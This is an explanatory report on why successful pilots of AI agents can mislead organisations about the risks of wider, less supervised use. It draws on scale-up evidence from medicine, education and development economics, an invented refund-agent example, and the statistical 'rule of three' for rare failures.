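# Why successful pilots mislead organisations about the risks of scaled AI autonomy

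## What a pilot can and cannot show about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, as well as producing text. Organisations that want to use one commonly begin with a pilot, which is a small, time-limited trial whose result they use to decide whether to use the agent more widely. If the agent does its work for a few weeks without serious trouble, managers tend to conclude that wider use is safe, so they give it more cases and supervise it less.

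A pilot is good evidence of how an agent behaves under the pilot's conditions, but it usually gives too little support for conclusions about wider use, because expansion changes most of those conditions. Some risks are present during the pilot but happen not to show, and others arise only after expansion.

Many organisations now face this decision. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were adopting agents in some form, with 29% still piloting and 23% past that stage. Firms volunteered and rated themselves, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares may be lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives lower figures for agents. In 2025, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI of some kind, but the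 share deploying agents was still in single digits in nearly every business function.

Business writers more often complain that pilots never lead anywhere. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), a summary of the same survey, describes a "deep execution gap" between early experiments and firm-wide use. Gartner, a market research company, expects organisations to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, according to TechRadar's *How to build AI agents that don’t break at scale*, an opinion piece by an employee of an AI vendor. This report is concerned instead with pilots that organisations expand on too little evidence. The two problems probably reinforce each other, since a company impatient to show that its pilots lead somewhere has a reason not to scrutinise a good result. Reversing the decision later can also be difficult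 because of escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a chosen course after bad news than its prospects justify.

### Autonomy and permissions

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The framework also distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its permissions. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person approving or directing each step. Permissions, which IMDA calls the "action-space", are what the agent is able to do, including which systems it can reach and whether it can change records there or only read them. One coding agent may need approval to open each file and be able to break almost nothing, while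 another may browse the web, write code and release it without asking anyone. Permissions limit how much damage a single error can do, while autonomy affects the chance that somebody catches the error before it does any.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways to measure an agent's autonomy: by its performance on tasks, by the role it plays towards its user, and by the role left to the user. The user's role is the most informative measure for pilots because it usually shrinks afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels based on that role. At the lowest, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for particular jobs. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step. At the highest, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch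 but has no other control. Most agents in use are not fully autonomous.

At the approver level, people may give meaningless approvals, and the framework lists how to prevent this as an open question. The problem matters a good deal for expansion because a company can keep the same approval rule on paper while people pay less and less attention to each approval. The agent then has more autonomy in practice, even though nobody decided to give it more.

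### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a company pilots an agent that handles customers' refund requests. The agent reads each request, checks the order, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to a person. It handles 3,000 cases in eight weeks. Staff volunteers run the pilot, and two attentive reviewers check the agent's work. The reviewers correct routine mistakes, such as a clumsy sentence in an email. The pilot has no serious failure, meaning an error costly enough that the company would count each one, such as a large refund paid to a fraudster. The company now plans to have the agent handle 1,000,000 cases a year, with lighter review.

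If the agent gets the amount slightly wrong in 2% of cases, the 3,000 pilot cases will include about 60 such errors, enough to estimate the rate fairly well and to see what sort of request causes them. The pilot can also show whether the agent works properly with the payment system, what a case costs, and whether the staff find the agent useful. The company therefore learns a lot about ordinary performance, but much less about rare and expensive errors, and less still about errors under conditions it has not yet created.

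### What changes at scale-up

Scale-up is the move from pilot to wide use, and it changes at least six things. For the refund agent they look roughly like this:

| What changes | In the pilot | After scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,000 in eight weeks, or 375 a week | 1,000,000 a year, or about 19,000 a week |
| Agents running at once | One or a few | Many |
| Users and tasks | Volunteers and a limited range of requests | All staff and every kind of request |
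| Permissions | Those chosen for the trial | Usually wider |
| Duration | Eight weeks | No fixed end |
| Human attention per case | Up to 13 minutes | About 15 seconds, with the same two reviewers |

At the planned rate, the agent would handle the pilot's entire caseload in a little over a day. The figures for attention assume that each reviewer works a 40-hour week and looks at every case. Two reviewers therefore have 80 hours a week to cover 375 cases in the pilot and about 19,000 afterwards. Maintaining the pilot's level of attention would take around 100 reviewers. Few companies would pay for that, since the agent was probably meant to save labour. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale.

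A short pilot can also miss events that the agent would face in longer use. Eight weeks in spring include no Christmas returns, and perhaps no change to the refund policy or update to the agent's underlying model.

Permissions are harder to keep track of, because they tend to stay in place while everything around them changes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An intruder who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent then inherits all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments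 without triggering an alert. The scenario shows why a review at launch reveals little about the later risk, which grows as more things come to depend on the same permissions.

A pilot usually runs only a few agents at once, on a small number of similar cases, with limited permissions and for a short time, while human attention is at its highest. This makes a good result hard to interpret. The refund agent may have caused no serious failure because it is reliable, or because reviewers caught several terrible decisions it had drafted. In the second case, the pilot tested the reviewers, and lighter review would remove the safeguard that prevented the failures. The company can tell which explanation is right only if it recorded what the reviewers corrected.

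The company also cannot add up the effects of the six changes one at a time, because they may interact. A larger caseload may be harmless while every case gets a careful look, and lighter review may be harmless while cases are few and simple, but the two together may not be. If each of the six conditions could take only two values, low or high, there would be 64 combinations. The pilot tested one of them, and the company plans to change nearly all six conditions at once.

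### Three reasons a risk goes unseen

A pilot can fail to reveal a risk because it included too few trials, because the trial conditions were unrepresentative, or because something that produces the risk was missing altogether. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

Someone who drives without a seat belt for two months and has no crash has learned almost nothing about seat belts. Crashes are rare and two months is a small sample, even if the roads and the driver are typical. The refund agent's clean record has the same weakness. With no serious failures in 3,000 cases, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If the small sample is the only problem, running the same pilot for long enough would eventually reveal the failure.

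Extending a pilot does not help when its conditions are unrepresentative. A buyer who test-drives a car only on dry roads will not find out how it brakes in heavy rain, however many times they drive it. In the refund pilot, the volunteers are the most likely source of distortion. People who volunteer to try new software are often patient with it, describe the case fully and notice when an answer looks strange. The agent may do worse with a tired employee who pastes in half of a customer's complaint. Formal testing has a similar problem, and the Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that many existing methods for evaluating the security of agents only partially capture real deployment conditions. Unrepresentative conditions can distort estimates of benefit as much as estimates of safety. Researchers call the decline in a programme's benefit between trial and ordinary use the voltage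 drop. An organisation can address the problem without enlarging the pilot, by changing who and what it includes.

The hardest case is a structurally invisible risk, which a pilot cannot show however carefully people watch, because the condition that produces it is absent at the pilot's scale. For example, a driver may find a shortcut through side streets that saves ten minutes every day for a month. If a navigation app then sends every driver in the district the same way, the side streets jam. The driver could have tested the shortcut for years without learning this, because the jam is caused by the number of people using the route.

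3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, describes a real pilot whose benefit also depended on its small scale. The pilot sent market prices by mobile phone to one group of farmers and withheld them from a comparison group. Any extra profit the first group made came partly from knowing more than the farmers they were competing with. That advantage disappears once everyone in the market has the prices, so even a perfectly accurate measurement of the pilot's benefit could fail to predict the benefit of the full programme.

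Agents create such conditions when they interact. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, and a second agent that protects revenue by blocking refunds above a certain amount. Each could pass its own pilot, because the conflict begins only when both are running. The framework notes that testing agents individually cannot predict some of the behaviour that emerges when several work together. The same conflict could arise a year after the refund agent's pilot if the company's finance department then installed its own agent.

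A condition can usually be treated as missing, rather than unrepresentative, if the company could not create it without making the pilot larger, though the line between the two is not always sharp. In a trial of 3,000 cases, the company can replace volunteers with ordinary staff, but it cannot put the load of a million cases a year on its payment system or make the agent as attractive a target for fraudsters as it will be when it controls a large share of all refunds. Simulation can supply some of the missing conditions, but only those somebody has thought of beforehand. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring because agents interact with their surroundings as they work and organisations cannot anticipate every risk before deployment.

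### When a pilot overstates the risk

A pilot can also make an agent look worse than it would be at scale. The first weeks with a new system bring faults that don't recur once the company fixes them. Staff are still learning what to ask for, and reviewers may flag decisions only because they are unfamiliar. A cautious manager may also have filled the trial with difficult cases. Size itself sometimes helps. 3ie points out that a larger programme's costs can rise more slowly than the number of people it serves. Similarly, a company with a million refunds a year can afford fraud checks that would not be worth the cost for 3,000.

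A single error rate can also make an agent look worse than it is if it lumps minor mistakes together with serious ones. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, told IMDA how it introduced an agent for its own IT requests. Before launch, it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of its decisions biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos has an interest in presenting its product well, but sorting requests this way is sensible however good the product is. An error rate that would be alarming for security changes may be tolerable for password resets,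 so a pilot that reports a single figure could lead a company to reject an agent for work it would have done safely.

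## Why results weaken between pilot and full scale

Researchers in medicine, education and development economics have long compared small trials with the larger programmes that followed, and have usually found that the benefit shrank. AI agents are too new to have a comparable record, so these fields are the best guide to what tends to go wrong after a successful pilot.

### Voltage drop and program drift

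The electrical comparison goes back to at least 2000. In a press release that October, AHRQ (2000), the US government's health research agency, described work by John Eisenberg and Elaine Power on why insurance does not guarantee good care. They listed seven obstacles, such as people not enrolling in insurance they are offered, and likened them to the voltage lost as current passes through resistance. Even if nine in ten people get past each obstacle, fewer than half get past all seven.

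Researchers later applied the term "voltage drop" to trials. *The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) describes the usual account, in which a programme's benefit falls between efficacy trials and effectiveness trials, and again in ordinary use. An efficacy trial tests whether something works in favourable conditions, with selected patients and skilled staff. An effectiveness trial uses conditions closer to normal. Program drift is the loss people expect when staff depart from the written protocol.

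A voltage drop can occur even if everyone follows the protocol exactly, because the patients, staff and places are more varied than before. Drift occurs only when somebody changes the programme. The refund agent would have a voltage drop if it began receiving badly written complaints from the general public. Regional offices would cause drift if they rewrote the agent's instructions or let it skip the order check.

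*The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) gives several reasons why results may weaken at scale. The pilot's result may have been a false positive, or its participants or situation may have been unusual. The situation includes who delivers the programme, its spillovers (effects on people or cases outside it), and the supply and cost of what it needs. The paper also recommends tracking benefits and costs together, since a programme that works equally well at scale can still become a bad investment if each extra case costs more.

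### Results that were partly luck

Sometimes a benefit seen in a pilot disappears at scale because it never existed. Suppose organisations test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. Each test detects 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. The tests then pass 80 good ideas and 45 useless ones, so only 64% of the apparent successes are real. If the organisations retest those 125 ideas on new people, 64 good ones and about two useless ones will pass, so about 97% of the remaining successes will be real. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues advise policymakers to wait until the probability that a programme works is at least 95%, which in practice means paying for more replications. They cite a reading programme that showed promise early on but had no discernible effect on reading when researchers repeated the test in five school districts in Oklahoma and Texas.

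Choosing the best of several pilots makes the problem worse. Even if each pilot's estimate is unbiased, the highest one will tend to be too high, because luck helped make it the highest. Suppose a company tests ten agents on 200 cases each, and all ten have a true accuracy of 90%. Luck alone will typically put the top scorer at about 93%. Its performance will then fall back to 90% in wider use, and the company may look for a fault in the rollout when nothing has changed.

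The largest study of this effect concerns nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two large US "nudge units" working with government. The average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

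About 70% of that gap comes from selective publication, made worse by small samples. Researchers and journals tend not to publish trials without a clear result. In the working-paper version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the median treatment group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. The median academic nudge trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and its measured effect had to be roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points, any significant positive result from such a trial will overstate the effect at least threefold, and the more accurate estimates will probably go unpublished.

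Most of the rest of the gap comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while the nudge units relied more on letters and emails. Nobody tested the same nudges in both settings, so the study is weak evidence that any particular nudge loses its effect at scale, but much stronger evidence that people who rely on published successes will expect too much. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the nudge units' average effect, the median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. People who ran nudges for a living came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

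A company considering an AI agent mostly hears about successes. Vendors choose which customers to write case studies about, and a department whose pilot went badly has little reason to present it to the board.

### Unusual participants and expert help

An accurate trial result can also fail to hold at full scale because the participants differed from the wider population. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe early studies in which fortified salt reduced anaemia. A later study of a broader population found no effect, perhaps because researchers had specifically recruited adolescent women for the early studies.

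The people delivering a programme seem to matter at least as much as those receiving it. In *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases in pilot versus efficacy/effectiveness trials*, Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020) found 39 pairs of published pilots and larger published trials of programmes against childhood obesity. Three reviewers independently checked every pair for nine generalisability biases. A generalisability bias is a feature of a pilot, such as expert staff or extra support, that distorts the result because the organisation will not keep it at scale.

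Specialist delivery was the most common difference between the early and later trials, appearing in 19 of the 39 pairs. In one parenting programme, a clinical psychologist who had co-written the materials led every session of the early trial. The later trial used facilitators who had qualified through a short course. Extra support appeared in 13 pairs. The support in a trial can be extensive. In an American school exercise programme, consultants made 3,089 visits to schools over two and a half years, about 55 per school, to coach teachers and solve problems. The visits stopped when the programme spread.

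Beets and colleagues measured benefit as an effect size, in standard deviations, to compare outcomes as different as body weight and hours of television. Specialist delivery was associated with a loss of 0.33 between pilot and larger trial, extra support with a loss of 0.35, and a shorter programme in the pilot with a loss of 0.34. A third of a standard deviation is roughly the distance between the middle person in a group and someone who does better than 63% of it. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss associated with extra support could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.64. The analysis examined each bias separately, so the losses may overlap and adding them together would be wrong.

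In eight pairs of pilot and larger trial, specialists delivered both, and the average effect fell by only 0.02. This is some of the best evidence that specialists were responsible for part of the pilots' success. Keeping them is expensive, however. In one school programme that Beets and colleagues describe, a consultant who visited one day a week accounted for 66% of the total cost. Specialists were especially likely to deliver small pilots, probably because a researcher can easily run a programme personally for 50 children but not for 5,000. Pilots with major government grants had the biases about as often as other pilots.

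*Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable*, a later study from 2024, suggests that these biases explain only part of the loss. It applied the same method to 47 pairs of trials on subjects other than obesity. Effects fell by an average of 0.38 where the pilot had a bias that the larger trial removed, and by 0.19 where the larger trial kept it. But they also fell by 0.24 where the reviewers found no bias. Luck probably accounts for some of that loss, because researchers are more likely to run a large trial after an encouraging pilot.

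Most of the trial investigators interviewed for *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials* (2022) agreed that pilots can inflate effects, citing reasons such as motivated participants and highly trained staff. Only nine offered a solution, generally to make the pilot resemble the larger trial. *Small studies, big decisions* (Beets, von Klinggraeff and colleagues, 2021) calls the belief that a larger trial will simply repeat the pilot's results "wishful thinking, yet common practice".

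### When another organisation takes over

Scaling up often means handing a programme to someone else. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the effect of such a handover in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), keeping the programme's design the same. They randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups. One group could hire an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract through the charity World Vision, another could hire one on identical terms through the Ministry of Education, and the third got no extra teacher. Pupils in the charity-run group finished 0.18 standard deviations ahead of those with no extra teacher. In the government-run group the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

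Those figures adjust for the schools' earlier test scores. Without that adjustment, the two arms barely differ, at 0.15 and 0.12. The adjustment is reasonable because the arms happened to start at different levels, but a contrast that depends on it so heavily deserves some caution.

The charity and government arms also differed in practice. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning in Kenya* that the charity's teachers were present 73% of the time and the government's 63%. When pay was late, government teachers waited about three months for it, compared with two for the charity's teachers. Fewer of the government teachers' schools had a monitoring visit. Of the monitoring and pay problems, only late pay was significantly linked to weaker results.

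Politics probably did more damage. The trial began in June 2010. That October, before the trial had produced any results, the ministry gave in to political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. The programme was supposed to work partly because teachers would have to perform well to keep their posts, and teachers in the government arm were less likely to believe that they would. The national expansion around the government arm may well have contributed to the gap between the two arms. The number of schools cannot explain the gap, since both arms had 64.

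Many rural labourers in northern Bangladesh go hungry each autumn before the harvest. Some could earn money elsewhere for a few months if they could pay for the journey, so a programme called No Lean Season offered them small, interest-free loans. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that pilots in 2008 and 2014 raised the share of households sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35%. The handover left the programme's design largely intact but changed the incentives of the people carrying it out.

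The programme then grew almost tenfold. It offered loans to 16,268 households in 2016 and 158,155 in 2017, according to *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* by the charity evaluator GiveWell. A randomised trial found no evidence that the 2017 programme increased migration. In 2018, the programme increased migration by at most 12 percentage points.

VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), an article by people involved in the programme, describes how the team researched in advance whether migration would weaken informal insurance between households, upset social norms or make migrants unhappy. The findings were encouraging enough for the team to continue. Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem instead to the loan officers of the local lender that ran the expanded programme.

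Their explanation divides households into three kinds: those that will send a migrant with or without a loan, those that never will, and those that will only if they get a loan. Nearly all the benefit goes to the third kind. But when a household takes a loan and sends a migrant, nobody can tell whether it would have sent one without it, so the lender judged its officers by the number of loans they made. An officer with a long list and little time does best by approaching people who already plan to travel, because they are the most likely to accept. Those loans count as successes even though the people would have travelled without them.

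In 2018, just over half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one. Those that remembered were more likely to have migrated before and to include several adult men, both signs that a household would migrate without help. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching households that would migrate anyway as into those that needed the loan. Memory is an imperfect measure of effort, though, because a family already planning a journey might be more likely to remember an offer to pay for it.

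The theory also doesn't explain why the 12-point increase came from the districts where the pilots had taken place, while the loans had no effect in neighbouring districts where households looked similar. GiveWell mentions other complications, including severe flooding in 2017 and an unpublished 2013 trial in which the programme had already failed, possibly because of political violence. The programme had therefore succeeded in two of three trials before the expansion. Mitchell and colleagues still describe their paper as preliminary.

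Even so, the mechanism is plausible and could easily recur in an office. A company might set each department a target for the number of cases its agent handles. Managers could meet it by sending the agent simple refunds that older software already paid automatically. Usage would look excellent, but the company would save almost nothing. In *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) conclude more generally that the new management a large programme needs can limit its effect even when the service itself barely changes.

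### Spillovers, staff and costs

Spillovers can shrink a real benefit. If thousands of extra migrants had arrived in the same towns, they might have pushed down wages or taken jobs from one another. Mitchell and colleagues tested for this by leaving some villages without loans in areas where most villages had them. People in the villages without loans became slightly more likely to migrate, so the spillover, if anything, helped. It is hard to predict whether a spillover will help or hurt, and a small trial often cannot measure the effect, as with 3ie's farmers and their market prices.

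Supply problems are easier to predict. Tennessee tested smaller classes in a randomised trial with promising results, and California later reduced class sizes across the state. This required far more teachers than any trial had. California could pay more for teachers of the same quality or accept less qualified ones. It hired more teachers with neither experience nor full certification, and the improvement was much smaller than in Tennessee, especially in schools with many disadvantaged pupils.

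When Tennessee followed up its trial by giving its poorest districts money for smaller classes, the districts largely spent it on other things. Average class size went from 26 to 25, and test scores did not improve. The districts barely carried out the programme that had worked in the trial, so this hardly counts as a voltage drop.

The company with the refund agent faces the same choice as California. Its first two reviewers were presumably among its best. To keep up the pilot's level of review, it needs another 98, and it could pay more for equally good people or settle for less experienced ones. Costs can also fall with scale. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite an American programme for improving behaviour in schools that became cheaper per school as states built up their own trainers. An agent's software can probably also become cheaper per refund, since connecting it to a payment system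 costs about the same for 3,000 refunds as for a million.

### Whether the benefit has to fall

Chambers and colleagues reject the assumption that a programme loses benefit as it expands beyond its trial. They argue that managers who expect a loss will accept it and miss the chance to fix its cause. Developers often perfect a treatment in a narrow trial, set it down in a fixed manual and then treat every departure from the manual as harmful, although the trial covered only a small range of patients and clinics. Chambers and colleagues would rather keep changing the treatment as evidence comes in from new places. They point out that software companies expect each release to improve on the last and that manufacturers revise the flu vaccine every season.

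This conflicts with the advice of Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, who want designers to specify a programme's essential parts before it expands so that drift does not remove them. The two views are more compatible than they look, because a designer who knows which parts matter can protect those and let staff change the rest. The refund agent's order check should probably be the same everywhere, while each office could choose the tone of its emails. But designers can seldom tell from a single successful pilot which parts mattered.

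Chambers and colleagues support their argument for improvement more with reasoning and analogy than with measured cases, and they invite others to test it. Few programmes seem to work the way they recommend. Rathod, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *Process Evaluations for the Scale-Up of Complex Interventions*, reviewed 56 studies of health programmes during expansion. Few of the studies reported using their findings to adjust the expansion while it was under way, and most evaluations appeared to be retrospective.

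Companies with AI agents can learn faster because they can log every case and send a correction to every copy of an agent on the same day, whereas retraining thousands of teachers takes years. But frequent updates also make the pilot's results less relevant, since after several updates the agent in use may differ considerably from the one the company tested.

There is no reliable figure for how often results weaken at scale. List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, repeats an estimate from his 2022 work that between 50 and 90 percent of results do, in fields from software development to medicine. The range is very wide, and a programme that loses a twentieth of its benefit counts the same as one that loses everything. The estimate is therefore a good reason to expect some loss, but it can't be used to calculate how much. List proposes collecting evidence about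 the constraints of wider use during the first trial, rather than after it has succeeded.

### The same biases in an agent pilot

Most of the biases that Beets and colleagues coded have a close counterpart in a company's trial of an agent:

| Bias | Pairs with the bias, out of 39 | Associated loss of effect size | Counterpart in an agent pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist delivery | 19 | 0.33 | The vendor's own engineers write the instructions and set up the agent |
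| Extra support | 13 | 0.35 | Engineers are on call and fix faults within the hour |
| Short duration | 15 | 0.34 | The trial ends before a busy season or a change of policy |
| Weaker measurement | 4 | 0.36 | Staff say whether they liked the answers, and nobody checks the payments |
| Unusual participants | 3 | No clear loss | The users are volunteers |
| Greater intensity | 1 | Too few pairs to estimate | Each user gets much more training than later users will |
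| Favourable setting | 0 | No pairs to estimate | The trial uses one department with tidy records and tasks chosen to suit the agent |

The losses in the table are for children's weight, diet and exercise, so a company cannot subtract them from an agent's accuracy, but they can help it decide which parts of a pilot to check. Vendor engineers' involvement is a particular concern, because they provide both specialist delivery and extra support. During the pilot, an engineer may notice that the agent misreads a certain type of receipt and correct its instructions that afternoon. The success rate the company records then reflects the work of both the agent and the engineer. If the engineer moves on to another customer after the launch, the next such fault may last for months.

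The evidence that using volunteers distorts pilot results is weaker than often assumed. Beets and colleagues found no clear loss of effect after pilots with unusual participants, but they compared only three pairs of studies and could easily have missed one. Volunteers may matter more in a pilot of an AI agent than in one of an exercise class, because what they type directly affects what the agent does. Selecting the tasks is probably a more serious problem than selecting the participants. If a manager leaves out disputed refunds because they are awkward, the pilot provides no information about how the agent handles them, however many easy refunds it includes.

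One well-documented case of an AI system doing worse outside its original setting involves a predictive model, not an agent. Epic, which supplies medical records software, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and theirs may come from different definitions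 of sepsis. Even so, a hospital relying on Epic's figures would have expected a much better system than it got.

A company can reduce these biases by testing under ordinary conditions from the start, or it can keep the favourable conditions at full scale. The results from the larger obesity trials that retained their specialists suggest that much of the benefit may last if the vendor's engineers stay. The company then has to count the engineers as part of the agent's cost.

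### Average benefit and rare harm

The trials in this section measured averages, such as the average test score in a school or the share of households that sent a migrant. Averages are suitable for deciding whether an agent will save money, but much less useful for judging its risks, which lie mostly in rare, very bad outcomes.

In January 2019 an overloaded truck fell onto a shelter where migrant workers at a brick kiln were sleeping, and killed 13 people. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* reports that five of the dead came from households in No Lean Season, and that four of those five were boys aged 15 to 17. The programme allowed only adults to travel, and staff checked identity cards, but they could not stop an adult from passing the money to a teenager. The accident was not the reason for the closure. The charity examined data from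 three randomised trials and found no evidence that the programme had increased underage migration overall.

That finding is reassuring about the average, but trials designed to detect changes in migration and income were very unlikely to record an accident of this kind, whether or not the loans made one more likely. Similarly, the refund company might correctly predict that the agent's savings per case will fall by a third after expansion, and still have no idea how often the agent will pay a large sum to a fraudster. It would have to count serious failures to estimate that, and none occurred in its pilot.

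## Failures too rare to appear in a pilot

When a pilot has no serious failures, an organisation can easily calculate an upper limit on how common such failures could plausibly be. For most pilots, that limit is too high to show that wider use is safe.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose every case has the same chance, p, of a serious failure, and the outcome of one case does not affect any other. A single case goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n cases go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of n cases would happen only 5% of the time:

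(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for medical pilots, and warns researchers not to infer that a treatment is harmless because a small trial showed no harm. A small pilot can still be useful if the harm is common. In the paper's example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

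Serious failures of an AI agent should be rare. The refund agent handled 3,000 cases without one, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its serious failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million cases a year would include 1,000 serious failures.

The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than one in twenty such pilots would have no failures. The true rate may be far lower, which people sometimes forget. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale. A very rare side effect can then look more common than it is because the trials were small.

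For the refund agent, a range of true rates would fit a clean pilot:

| True rate of serious failure | Chance that 3,000 cases include none | Expected failures in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

If the true rate of serious failures is 1 in 10,000, the pilot will probably miss the problem, and the company will then have about 100 such failures a year.

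Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without a failure. At the pilot's pace of 375 cases a week, that is more than 15 years. Only wider use can supply so many cases, which is one reason to expand in stages. Weaker claims need far fewer cases. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses the rule of three to plan a few hundred runs per condition, enough to show that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time.

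A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the difference by calculating how far a clean test should move someone who initially considers two failure rates equally likely, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean trials should make that person about 93% sure of the lower rate. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same 520 trials should leave them only 51% sure. The refund pilot's 3,000 cases would get them to 54%. A single serious failure in the pilot would have shifted their view more, making them 63% sure of the higher rate.

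### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that cases are independent, that the pilot has the same mix of cases as later use, and that somebody notices every failure.

Independence can fail because agents that share a model or a data source may go wrong together, or because of how a tester counts trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and made 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. Similarly, running 30 refund requests 100 times each does not test 3,000 different requests. The paper also notes that a reported 0% may be rounded. In 3,000 cases, as many as 14 failures would round down to 0%.

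The bound may not apply if the pilot's mix of cases differs from the mix after launch. Suppose disputed refunds will make up 1% of requests, and the agent fails seriously on one in 20 of them. That would cause 500 serious failures a year. A pilot without disputes would miss the problem, and even one with the normal share would include only 30 disputes. There is a 21% chance that the agent would handle all 30 without a serious failure. A company can expose such gaps by applying the rule to each group of cases separately. Thirty disputes without a serious failure show only that the serious failure rate for disputes is below about 10%.

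The bound is higher if the company misses some failures. If it would notice only half of all serious failures, its 3,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 1,500 cases in which every failure would be noticed, and the bound doubles to 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. The length of follow-up matters for refunds too, since a fraudulent payment may come to light only when the real customer complains two months later.

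Kaur points out that a failure rate depends partly on what the tester counts as a failure, and that a stricter definition can allow a test to detect a problem that would otherwise be too rare to appear. The refund company could count every large payment the agent tried to make to the wrong person, whether or not a reviewer stopped it. If such attempts happen once in 1,000 cases, there is a 95% chance that at least one will occur during the pilot. The company would still have to work out how many would succeed under lighter review.

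### Why the average cost misleads

Managers often summarise a pilot by its average cost per case. This works poorly when a few failures account for most of the cost.

Suppose the refund agent makes a routine error in 2% of cases, costing $5 each time, and a serious failure in one case in 10,000, costing $20,000 each time. Routine errors then cost an average of 10 cents per case and serious failures cost $2, so the true average is $2.10 per case, or $2.1 million a year.

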